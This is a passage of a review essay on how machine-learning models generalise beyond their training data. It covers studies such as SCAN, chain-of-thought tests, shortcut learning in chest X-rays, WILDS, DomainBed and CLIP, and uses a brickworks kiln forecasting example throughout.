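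When candidates are easy to check, a system can make up for unreliable first attempts by producing many and keeping the best. Claude's campaigns used structure-prediction models for this check. Of the designs Claude ranked first for each target, 49% bound, compared with 27% of all designs. Medical advice has no equivalent check yet. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* reports that when general models graded the answers, their rankings often differed from those of the specialists, and the models were systematically overconfident. A hospital comparing the quality of systems' advice still has to pay doctors to read the answers.

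## Experiments in which the training data are fully known

When researchers compare finished systems, they can seldom prove that a test question was new to a model. Writing the whole training set themselves solves this problem. With a small artificial task, they can list every possible example, hold some back for testing, and choose exactly how those differ from the rest. They can also check whether the training data contained enough information to work out the right answer, which matters when judging a failure.

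### New combinations of familiar words

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a small language of commands. The learner must translate a command such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions, JUMP JUMP. The language has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. "Twice" has the same effect on every verb, so a learner that had worked out the rules could follow any command. Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and were then the leading type of network for machine translation.

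| Test commands | Training commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | The other 80% | 99.8% |
| Those needing 24 to 48 actions | Those needing up to 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump" | "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | 1.2% |

When the test commands were a random sample, the networks reached 93% accuracy after training on about 840 commands, a small part of the language. But the same kind of network could learn "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump" and still fail on "jump twice".

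The results for "turn left" suggest why. Turning left is also part of the correct output for commands such as "walk left", so it appeared in many contexts during training, while jumping appeared only on its own. The network's internal values for "run" were similar to those for "look" and "walk", but its values for "jump" were not close to those for any other command.

Adding combinations with "jump" to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining combinations to 38.3% with 8 examples, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. Lake and Baroni suspect that people would need no such examples. For a factory that introduces a new type of brick, the difference between no examples and 32 may not matter much, unless each example is expensive.

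*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) confirmed and strengthened these findings. However, in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues found that SCAN does not always test the kind of generalisation its designers intended. When they reversed the task, so that networks had to recover the command from the actions, models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well. A high score on SCAN is therefore weak evidence that a network has a general ability to recombine what it has learned.

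### Practice on many related tasks

Six years after introducing SCAN, Lake and Baroni largely solved the "jump" problem by changing how they trained an ordinary transformer (*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, 2023). They used meta-learning, which means training a network on many small learning problems so that it becomes better at learning new ones. Each of their 100,000 training problems had its own randomly generated language. The network received example instructions with their outputs, then a new instruction to carry out. For example, it might see what "dax" and "wif" mean, and what "fep" does to "wif", then have to carry out "dax fep".

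The meanings changed from one problem to the next, so the network could not succeed by memorising them. It had to infer them from the examples and combine them. It had only 1.4 million adjustable numbers, which stayed fixed during testing. It gave systematically correct outputs 82.4% of the time on a language absent from its training, compared with 80.7% for 25 people.

For SCAN, the researchers swapped the meanings of words of the same type between training problems. The error rate on combinations with "jump" fell from 99.27% to 0.22%, with no change in the type of network. This is good evidence for the one-method version of the general-purpose claim, since a general architecture could learn to combine words without built-in grammar rules. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a similar result with colours and animals. After meta-learning, a network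 did well on pairs missing from the examples.

However, the new training did not help with longer outputs. On SCAN commands that needed more actions than any in training, the error rate was still 100%. It was also 100% for three types of new sentence structure in COGS, a test of translating English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni explain that meta-learning works when it makes a new problem resemble the practice problems, and does not automatically extend to forms of generalisation the network has not practised.

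Someone also has to design the practice, which for SCAN required knowing only which words were interchangeable. Designing it for a kiln would require knowing which conditions can vary and which relationships stay the same when they do.

### Calculations with many steps

Some tasks require a long sequence of familiar steps. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. Without extra training, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. The team then fine-tuned the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect GPT-3's pretraining text, so this experiment was less controlled than SCAN, but the researchers knew exactly which sizes of problem the fine-tuning had covered.

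GPT-3 became almost perfect on new multiplications of those sizes but failed on larger ones. Training it on the written working as well as the answers did not solve the problem. Nor did continuing the training for 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000. The longer training was meant to produce "grokking", a delayed improvement that sometimes appears long after a network has fitted its training examples.

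Correct answers were more common when the steps they required had appeared often in the training data. In one test on four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size excluded from the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. Both findings suggest that the model was partly matching patterns it had learned, without carrying out the whole method.

Dziri and colleagues also argue that errors accumulate. If each step has an independent probability ε of going wrong, and a single mistake ruins the answer, the probability of getting all n steps right is

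(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, this is 90% for 10 steps but only 37% for 100.

In a second version of the argument, a calculation that has gone wrong has a probability of at most c of returning to the right path at each step. As the number of steps grows, the upper limit on accuracy approaches

c / (c + ε)

If ε is 1%, this limit is about 9% when c is 0.1% and 90% when c is 9%. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε because a model would recover from an error only by chance. This was reasonable for models that wrote out their working once and never checked it, but checking of the kind o3 did on its own programs raises c. The argument therefore shows that long calculations need some way to correct errors, but not that a network can never perform them.

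### Written reasoning on unfamiliar tasks

Language models often do better when they write out intermediate steps before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps models with tasks that differ from their training data. They trained small language models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so NCCY becomes CCYN. Each training example contained a string, the names of two operations, the intermediate string and the answer.

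| Difference between test and training | Working and answer both correct |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| One or both operations unfamiliar | 0% |
| Strings of 2, 3, 5 or 6 letters instead of 4 | 0% |

The scores of zero on unfamiliar operations provide little evidence about reasoning, because no learner could know what "shift" means if it had never appeared in the training data. The new combination of familiar operations is a fairer test. The training examples covered rotating twice, rotating then shifting, and shifting then rotating, and the test required shifting twice. The models wrote the correct intermediate string every time but almost always gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models copying the most similar pattern from training.

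The opposite mismatch occurred in another test, in which models that had learned only to rotate and then shift had to shift and then rotate. They wrote the wrong intermediate string but reached the right answer every time, because the order of these two operations does not affect the result. A model's written reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to whether it can perform the steps.

The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Their experiment strongly supports this, but only for models with very narrow training. These models were trained on at most three combinations of operations, whereas Lake and Baroni's network was trained on 100,000 different problems. The failure was also easy to repair, since the models quickly learned an unfamiliar combination when examples of it made up just 0.015% of the data in a further round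 of training.

Length is a more persistent problem, and it also affected the networks trained on SCAN and multiplication. This is partly because a transformer needs numerical markers for the position of each item, and longer inputs have positions that never occurred in training. Zhao and colleagues improved results on other lengths by changing how they packed the training text, so that the models trained on a range of lengths. They also cite work by Cho and colleagues, whose models generalised well in arithmetic only when the position markers reflected the structure of the calculation. A person who understood the task had built that structure into the markers.

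### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

A network can also generalise well on the task it was trained for without learning the principle behind it. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the fact that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, which also applies to many other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

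Here F is the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits. It predicted the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. Those examples should have been nearly enough if the transformer had learned something like Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. When they used a program to search for a formula that matched the predictions, it found a nonsensical law that changed with the sample of data.

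The team also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. They repeatedly fitted a model to small artificial datasets and examined how it filled in the missing answers. In the board game Othello, for example, two different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. A model that represents the board properly should give both sequences the same answer, and should usually give different answers for different positions. The second condition is needed because a model that gave one answer to everything would satisfy the first. The Othello models tended to treat positions with the same legal next moves as the same, even when the boards differed.

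This matters to someone who wants to reuse the model for more than forecasting orbits, because models that did better on the probe also did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depended on the same underlying state.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to a few design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate symbol. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion symbols, the network had only a rough map of space, which made it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces.

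Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up because the network made each new prediction from its earlier ones, so the researchers added random noise to the training inputs to make the network more tolerant of them. With these two changes, the network learned to fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue it, much as Kepler had done.

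To get from Kepler to Newton, they restricted the network to the most recent positions. Newton's laws imply that, over a short interval Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which depends on where it is relative to the sun. The current and previous positions are therefore enough to predict the next one. A network with a long record can fit an ellipse instead, but one with only the latest positions cannot easily do so. The restricted network developed an internal representation of the gravitational force.

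None of these changes gave the network the law of gravitation, which supports the view that fairly general assumptions can be enough. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Liu and colleagues used simpler data, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun. They also knew which law they were looking for. A short record suits planets, but a kiln holds heat for hours, and its current temperature may not show how hot the bricks are inside. Someone would have to know this or discover it by testing different lengths of record.

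### Rare types of program and entirely new ones

The experiments so far mostly tested kinds of input that were missing from training. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) compared this with a milder change, in which familiar kinds of example become more or less common, as when the brickworks has more start-ups.

A transformer received 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs from a short program, which was a formula with up to six operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. It had to write a program that reproduced all the pairs. The researchers listed about 7 million such programs and measured how similar any two were in behaviour (the shape of the graph) and in structure (how the operations fit together).

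To study changes in frequency, they built three training sets of a million programs each. One spread its programs evenly across behaviours, another spread them evenly across structures, and the third, called "diverse", was designed for variety in both. The table shows how often each model's first attempt was correct.

| Training set | Tested on behaviour set | Tested on structure set | Tested on diverse set |
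|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 30.5% | 10.6% | 9.9% |
| Structure | 13.2% | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| Diverse | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.3% |

The model trained on diverse data had almost the same accuracy on all three tests, but the model trained on the behaviour set was much more accurate when the test came from the same distribution as its training data. A team that knows what mix of cases to expect may do best to train on that mix. If it does not know, diverse training offers some protection but lowers peak performance.

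To study types missing from training, the researchers trained models on the most typical 80% of programs and tested them on the other 20%. Accuracy was 13.1% on both familiar and unfamiliar behaviours, but it fell from 18.8% on familiar structures to 13.0% on unfamiliar ones, a relative fall of about 30%. The models could often produce an unfamiliar curve from a familiar arrangement of operations, but they were worse at finding an unfamiliar arrangement.

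This loss is substantial but much smaller than the almost complete failure on "jump" in SCAN. The variety of the training programs is a likely reason, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Larger models did better on all the tests, but each further gain in accuracy of the same size required multiplying the computing power, and the models still did worse on new structures. Voigt and colleagues suggest pairing networks with search programs that deliberately try new structures.

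### Combining networks with explicit rules

Some researchers conclude that a system should contain rules that hold for inputs of any size. Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit logic, a problem-solving program or a proof checker. For example, a system for adding long handwritten numbers could use a network to recognise the digits and an ordinary program to add them. The network would need examples of handwriting, but the program's addition rule would work for numbers of any length.

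Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, cite encouraging results on tests that many ordinary networks fail. One system did better than purely neural ones on sums longer than those in training, and on versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, that had more disks. Another learned from small examples to sort and to reason about networks of connections, and could then handle larger ones. These problems are structured and have known rules, so the results do not show that the approach would work equally well for a process that nobody fully understands.

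A system can also satisfy explicit rules without learning what they were meant to teach. Suppose a system sees pictures of three digits and learns only that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by reading every picture as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. In another example from Marra and colleagues, a driving system learns to treat pedestrians as red lights, since it must stop for both. This causes no trouble until someone reuses the system in an emergency vehicle, which may pass a red light but must not hit a pedestrian. Exact reasoning over many possible combinations can also require a great deal of computation. Incorrect or overly strict rules can make a system worse.

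*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a model generalises beyond its training distribution only if its calculation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. It argues that the known repairs work because a person built the right structure into the network. It cites Delétang and colleagues' study of 20,910 models, in which the type of architecture predicted whether a model would generalise, and in some cases no amount of extra data or training helped.

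That claim fits the evidence on length quite well, but it seems too strong as a general rule. Voigt and colleagues' models sometimes found programs with new structures that nobody had built in. Lake and Baroni's later network had a standard architecture and learned from varied practice to combine new words. Rocha and colleagues' point about the role of people is better supported, because people designed that practice even though they did not write its rules into the network. An approximate forecast may also be good enough for a brickworks, whereas multiplication has to be exact.

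### Whether small experiments apply to large models

The main objection to this evidence is that small networks trained on toy problems may reveal little about frontier models, which learn from vast amounts of text and code. Many of the models in these experiments were thousands of times smaller. Voigt and colleagues also had their models write a program without intermediate reasoning, and they acknowledge that chain-of-thought might change the results.

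Zhao and colleagues tried to answer the objection by repeating their tests on models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, all trained from scratch, and found the same pattern. They also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter tasks. Both scored 100% on familiar combinations, but on new ones they scored 8.52% and 0.01% respectively. After learning to apply two operations, they almost always failed to apply one or three. Pretraining on a large body of text did not by itself prevent these failures.

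However, the fine-tuning was as narrow as the original training, and it may have taught the models to reproduce one pattern instead of using abilities they already had. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what can happen when a company fine-tunes a general model on a narrow set of its own examples, but much weaker evidence about a frontier model without such fine-tuning.

The contrast with Lake and Baroni's network suggests that varied training may matter more than network size. That network was thousands of times smaller than LLaMA3-8B, yet it handled new combinations because it had been trained to make them. Frontier models have far more varied training than any network in these experiments, so they should fail on fewer new combinations. Outside researchers cannot use these experiments to predict which ones, because the failures depend on training data they cannot inspect.

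## Tests on data from new places, devices and populations

Small artificial tasks let researchers control every difference between training and test data, but hospitals and factories have to deal with differences that come from real cameras, buildings and people. To measure their effect, researchers train a model on data from some places, devices or groups and test it on data from others. Accuracy usually falls, sometimes by a few percentage points and sometimes to the level of guessing.

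### Shortcuts

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a robotics student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to steer a military Humvee. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes how he drove for a few minutes while the network learned from a camera and his steering, then let it drive. This worked until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He tested the network extensively with different images and found that it had been using the roadside grass to find the direction of the road.

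The network was using the grass as a shortcut, and a test on held-back footage of similar roads would not have revealed this because those roads had grass too. A non-specialist could understand the cause once Pomerleau knew it, but somebody had to think of testing the network on a road without grass.

Shortcuts still appear when training data are narrow. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small network from scratch on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which 95% of the training waterbirds are shown against water and 95% of the training landbirds against land. The network recognised only 10.9% of waterbirds shown on land, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This figure is not typical of image networks, because the training objective was an unusual one that rewards a network for keeping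 its internal values for different classes apart. Zhou and colleagues also proved that a network can satisfy this objective perfectly using the background alone, even when a completely reliable feature is available.

### Models that look identical until the data change

Training data sometimes make a shortcut hard to avoid. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of skin photographs in which doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks help predict the diagnosis, so a model must use them to get the best score on held-back photographs.

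D'Amour and colleagues focused more on cases in which the data neither favour the shortcut nor rule it out. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-back data. Suppose that fuel and temperature always rise together in the kiln log. One network may rely on fuel and another on temperature, and both will have the same error on held-back records, so the engineer can't tell from the log which one to keep. If the brickworks then installs a more efficient burner, the first network's forecasts will be too low, while the second's will still be right.

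To find out how common this is, the team trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on distorted ones.

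A larger network, pretrained on 300 million images, was much more accurate on the distorted images but had the same problem. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with very low contrast.

The researchers repeated the experiment with ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar types of camera, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new type. A clinic with the new camera could not have used the original test to choose between them.

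These results fit the one-method version of the general-purpose claim, since the same method produced both the better and the worse copies. They are harder to reconcile with the no-expert version, because a team can easily train ten copies but can't choose between them without knowing which conditions will vary in use.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, propose a way to rank models by how well they will perform in a new setting, without data from that setting. Their method traces which connections a network uses to recognise each class, then scores how consistent those connections are across kinds of image and how distinct they are between classes. On PACS, a benchmark with four styles of image, the method's ranking of 48 models had a correlation of 0.88 with their actual ranking on an unseen style. This could help a team choose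 a model, but a ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough.

### New photographs of familiar objects

Even a mild shift can lower accuracy considerably. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave label checkers the same instructions. Accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, with the best model falling from 83% to 72%.

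Chance could explain only about one point of this drop. Years of adjusting models to suit the original test images does not seem to explain the rest, because the newest models should then have lost the most accuracy. They lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, accuracy returned almost to its original level. A small difference in how people filtered the photographs had therefore lowered accuracy by as much as the field had raised it in about five years.

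In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues made a harder test by photographing objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Models performed 40–45% worse on it than on other benchmarks. In a reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji objected that the models had been given whole cluttered scenes when their task was to recognise one object. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) notes that showing the models only the object removed a large part of the drop. Unfamiliar angles still cause some errors. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) reports that networks do worst on objects turned 90° from their usual position.

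Newer models have recovered most of the lost accuracy. In the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, the standard network scored 25.9% on ObjectNet and the larger pretrained one 52.0%. In *Perception Encoder* (2025), Bolya and colleagues at Meta reported 88.2% on ObjectNet, 85.4% on ImageNet and 80.2% on ImageNetV2. The gap between the two ImageNet tests was about 5 points, down from 11 for the best model in 2019. However, their model was trained on billions of captioned images, which may have included many objects at odd angles and in odd places.

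### Accuracy on the line

The stable ranking on ImageNetV2 was part of a wider pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on data that differed from it. For many kinds of difference, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the line explained 99.6% of the variation after the researchers stretched both scales near 0% and 100%.

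Recht and colleagues had fitted a simpler line to their own results:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 70% on the original test would score about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. Improving a model on familiar data therefore improved it on the new data too, but it still scored lower on the new data.

Miller and colleagues found such lines for satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras. Changing the size of the training set, the length of training or the model's settings moved a model along the line but not off it. Neural networks and much older methods fell on the same lines. This regularity was surprising because the bound on error after a shift allows accuracy in the new setting to vary widely.

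A buyer cannot always find the best model for new data by choosing the one with the best score on familiar data. In one test, models had to detect tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new slides. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the results more predictable. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

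*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that when training data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features, models with higher accuracy on familiar data can have lower accuracy elsewhere. A factory that chooses a model by its score on an unreliable log may therefore get one that does worse on new data.

### Shifts from real applications

The broadest collection of real shifts in data is *WILDS*, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled with specialists from the relevant fields. The table below shows six of its ten datasets. Each row uses its own measure, with 100 as the best possible score, so scores are comparable only within a row.

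| Task | What differs in the test | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Identifying animals in photographs | Camera location | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detecting heads of wheat | Continent | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Predicting molecules' results in laboratory tests | Core structure of the molecule | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| Completing computer code | Software project | 75.4 | 67.9 |
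| Detecting toxic comments | Score for the worst group, not the average | 92.2 | 56.0 |

A model can score lower in a new place because the task is harder there, rather than because it has failed to generalise. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to count where the plants grow close together. To allow for this, Koh and colleagues trained another model partly on fields from the test region and scored both models on the same fields. The model trained partly on that region scored the 63.3 shown in the table, so most of the gap comes from unfamiliarity with the region.

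The table shows how much a shift can reduce performance, but not the effect of a typical shift, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with large drops. They left out several real shifts that made little difference, including changes of location when recognising objects seen from cars and changes of product type when judging the tone of reviews.

Such benchmarks are also biased in the other direction, because somebody must have expected the shift, collected data on both sides of it and labelled those data in the same way. WILDS can compare hospitals because researchers thought to gather slides from several. Benchmarks don't cover changes that nobody expected, so Pomerleau could not have predicted the problem at the bridge from a good score on all ten datasets.

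### Training methods designed for new settings

Researchers have tried to solve the problem with training methods that can be applied in any field. Most of these methods use data from several settings, such as different hospitals, and push the network towards patterns that hold in all of them. One method, CORAL, penalises a network if the averages of its internal values, or the correlations between them, differ between settings.

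*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets, using a test suite called DomainBed. The researchers held out one setting at a time, trained on the others and gave every method the same opportunity for tuning. Across 45,900 training runs, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best special method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the researchers chose the final models.

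Many earlier papers had reported larger gains, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ordinary training beat the best published results on the four datasets where they compared the two. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and altered copies of the training images. Weak baselines partly explained the earlier gains, as they did in gene perturbation.

WILDS gave much the same result. Three special methods mostly failed to improve on ordinary training and sometimes did much worse. The clear exception was toxic comments, where a method that gives extra weight to the groups with the most errors raised the worst group's score from 56.0 to 70.0. In *Finding lost DG* (2022), Li, Gouk and Hospedales reached a similar conclusion from theory and recommended ordinary training with a carefully chosen limit on the model's complexity.

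A DomainBed result suggests why general remedies are so hard to find. In a set of coloured digits, the link between colour and label differs from one setting to another. When the researchers used the training settings to choose the final models, a method called invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ordinary training scored 52.0%. When they used some labelled images from the new setting to choose, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. The method could ignore colour, but only if somebody knew enough about the new setting to choose the right model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that every method, including ordinary training, relies on the assumption that something stays the same between settings, and that nobody can test that assumption in advance.

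### Chest X-rays

Medical imaging provides some of the clearest examples of networks passing a normal test by relying on shortcuts. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia using about 158,000 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on held-back X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on.

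The networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. This helped them predict pneumonia because about 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai showed it, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Zech and colleagues calculated that a rule using only the hospital system would score 0.861 on the combined data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on X-rays from both systems scored 0.931 on held-back X-rays from those systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from the third system, in Indiana.

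Adding a second hospital had therefore given the network a new shortcut. More data would have helped if the hospitals' pneumonia rates had been similar, or if the team had balanced them before training. Someone who knew how each hospital selected patients for X-rays could have anticipated the problem.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a more extreme case in networks for detecting COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, researchers often got X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. The networks scored above 0.99 on held-back images but only about 0.7 on images from new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues traced part of the problem to text markers on the images and how patients were positioned. A radiologist would know that a letter in the corner is not a sign of disease, but would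 notice the error only by examining what the network was using.

Later evidence suggests that scores usually fall on outside data, though seldom as far as this. Of the 86 deep learning algorithms for radiology that Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed, 81% performed worse on outside data, and 24% scored at least 0.10 lower on the same scale. Simple corrections can repair some of these losses, as standardising the colours did for Aguilar and colleagues' tumour slides, but choosing that correction requires someone who knows that hospitals stain and scan tissue differently.

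### Molecules unlike the training set

Drug designers want to know how a small molecule, called a ligand, will fit into a protein. Models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the shape of the protein and the position of the ligand together. The usual test uses structures published after the cutoff date of the model's training data, but a new structure can be very similar to an old one because chemists often study a well-known protein again with a slightly altered ligand.

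In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) tested four leading models, including AlphaFold 3, on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 structures published after the models' training cutoff. They grouped the structures by how closely they resembled anything in the training data and found that the models were less accurate on structures with less resemblance. They concluded that the models had largely memorised ligand positions.

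The models performed somewhat better on ligands that bind to many different proteins than on ligands they had seen in only one binding site. This is consistent with the experiments on artificial languages, in which varied training helped networks combine familiar parts in new ways.

An average score can hide this weakness. Suppose a model places 90% of familiar ligands correctly but only 30% of unfamiliar ones. It will score 78% on a test where 80% of the cases are familiar, but a laboratory working on a new kind of protein should expect 30%. GPT-6.2's high score on the public structures in PoseBusters could hide the same weakness. Sorting test cases by similarity takes little effort and would be just as useful to the brickworks, which could report its forecast errors separately for common and rare kiln conditions.

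### Does broad pretraining make everything familiar?

Defenders of general models can reply that most of these failures came from narrow training, and that few inputs would be new to a model trained on images of almost everything. The best-studied test of this idea is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP can label a picture by comparing it with written descriptions, without training on ImageNet's examples.

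CLIP broke the earlier pattern by reducing the gap in accuracy between ImageNet and seven shifted test sets by up to 75%, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), by Radford and colleagues. Researchers call this effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy on shifted data than a model's ImageNet accuracy would usually predict.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang and colleagues used CLIP's method to train models on ImageNet photographs with captions. These models were no more robust than ordinary models trained on the same photographs, so CLIP's advantage must have come from its much broader training data rather than from the captions. But those data might simply have included pictures like the ones in the tests.

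Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this by removing pictures from a public training set of about 200 million and training CLIP again from scratch. For a test on sketches, they removed every training picture that was more similar to a test sketch than any picture in ImageNet was, about 8.3 million in total. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, whereas an ordinary ImageNet model with the same score on photographs would be expected to reach about 14%. Close copies of the test images therefore explained little of CLIP's advantage.

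But removing the closest matches left many other sketches in the training set, so a model trained without sketches of dogs could still learn what a sketch looks like from sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed the whole style in a second experiment, reported in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 training pictures by hand, used them to train a classifier that separated photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions, and kept 57 million pictures that were almost certainly photographs.

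| Training set (57 million pictures) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures, so adding photographs did not reduce it. The second experiment is better evidence about generalisation to a new style, because it removed the whole style and not just the nearest examples.

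The reply still holds fairly well as practical advice despite this result. Someone who wants to classify drawings will not mind that CLIP succeeds because it was trained on other drawings. Photographs also helped, since models trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. A company with a few thousand images of its own may therefore do well to start from a broadly pretrained model and add examples from the setting where it will be used.

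The reply is weaker for data that rarely appear on the public web, such as images from a new medical scanner or the inside of a particular kiln. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, ImageNet pretraining changed the relationship between accuracy on old and new data for wildlife cameras but not for satellite images, and it did not make the tumour results predictable. Current models have much broader pretraining, so these results may not apply to them. But even with the broadest pretraining, a model cannot detect a change of clay that does not affect the kiln's readings.

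## How frontier models handle problems unlike their training data

Frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, have trained on so much text, code and imagery that researchers struggle to find problems that are certainly new to them. To test the models on unfamiliar problems, researchers alter ones that were probably in the training data, invent games with unexplained rules, or set questions nobody has answered. Scores have risen quickly since 2024, but much faster on some kinds of problem than on others.

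### Altered school problems

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school-level word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By 2024 leading models answered about 95% of them correctly, but the questions and solutions had been on the web for years, so the models might have memorised some of them. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) investigated this by turning 100 of the problems into templates, so that a program could change the names and numbers without changing the reasoning. The study tested more than 20 models on 50 versions of each problem.

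Most models did slightly worse on the altered problems, which is weak evidence of memorisation. The score of a model that is right 95% of the time will typically vary by about 2 percentage points between sets of 100 questions by chance (√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) ≈ 0.022). Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argue in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* that chance could explain much of the variation. They add that the altered problems tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder.

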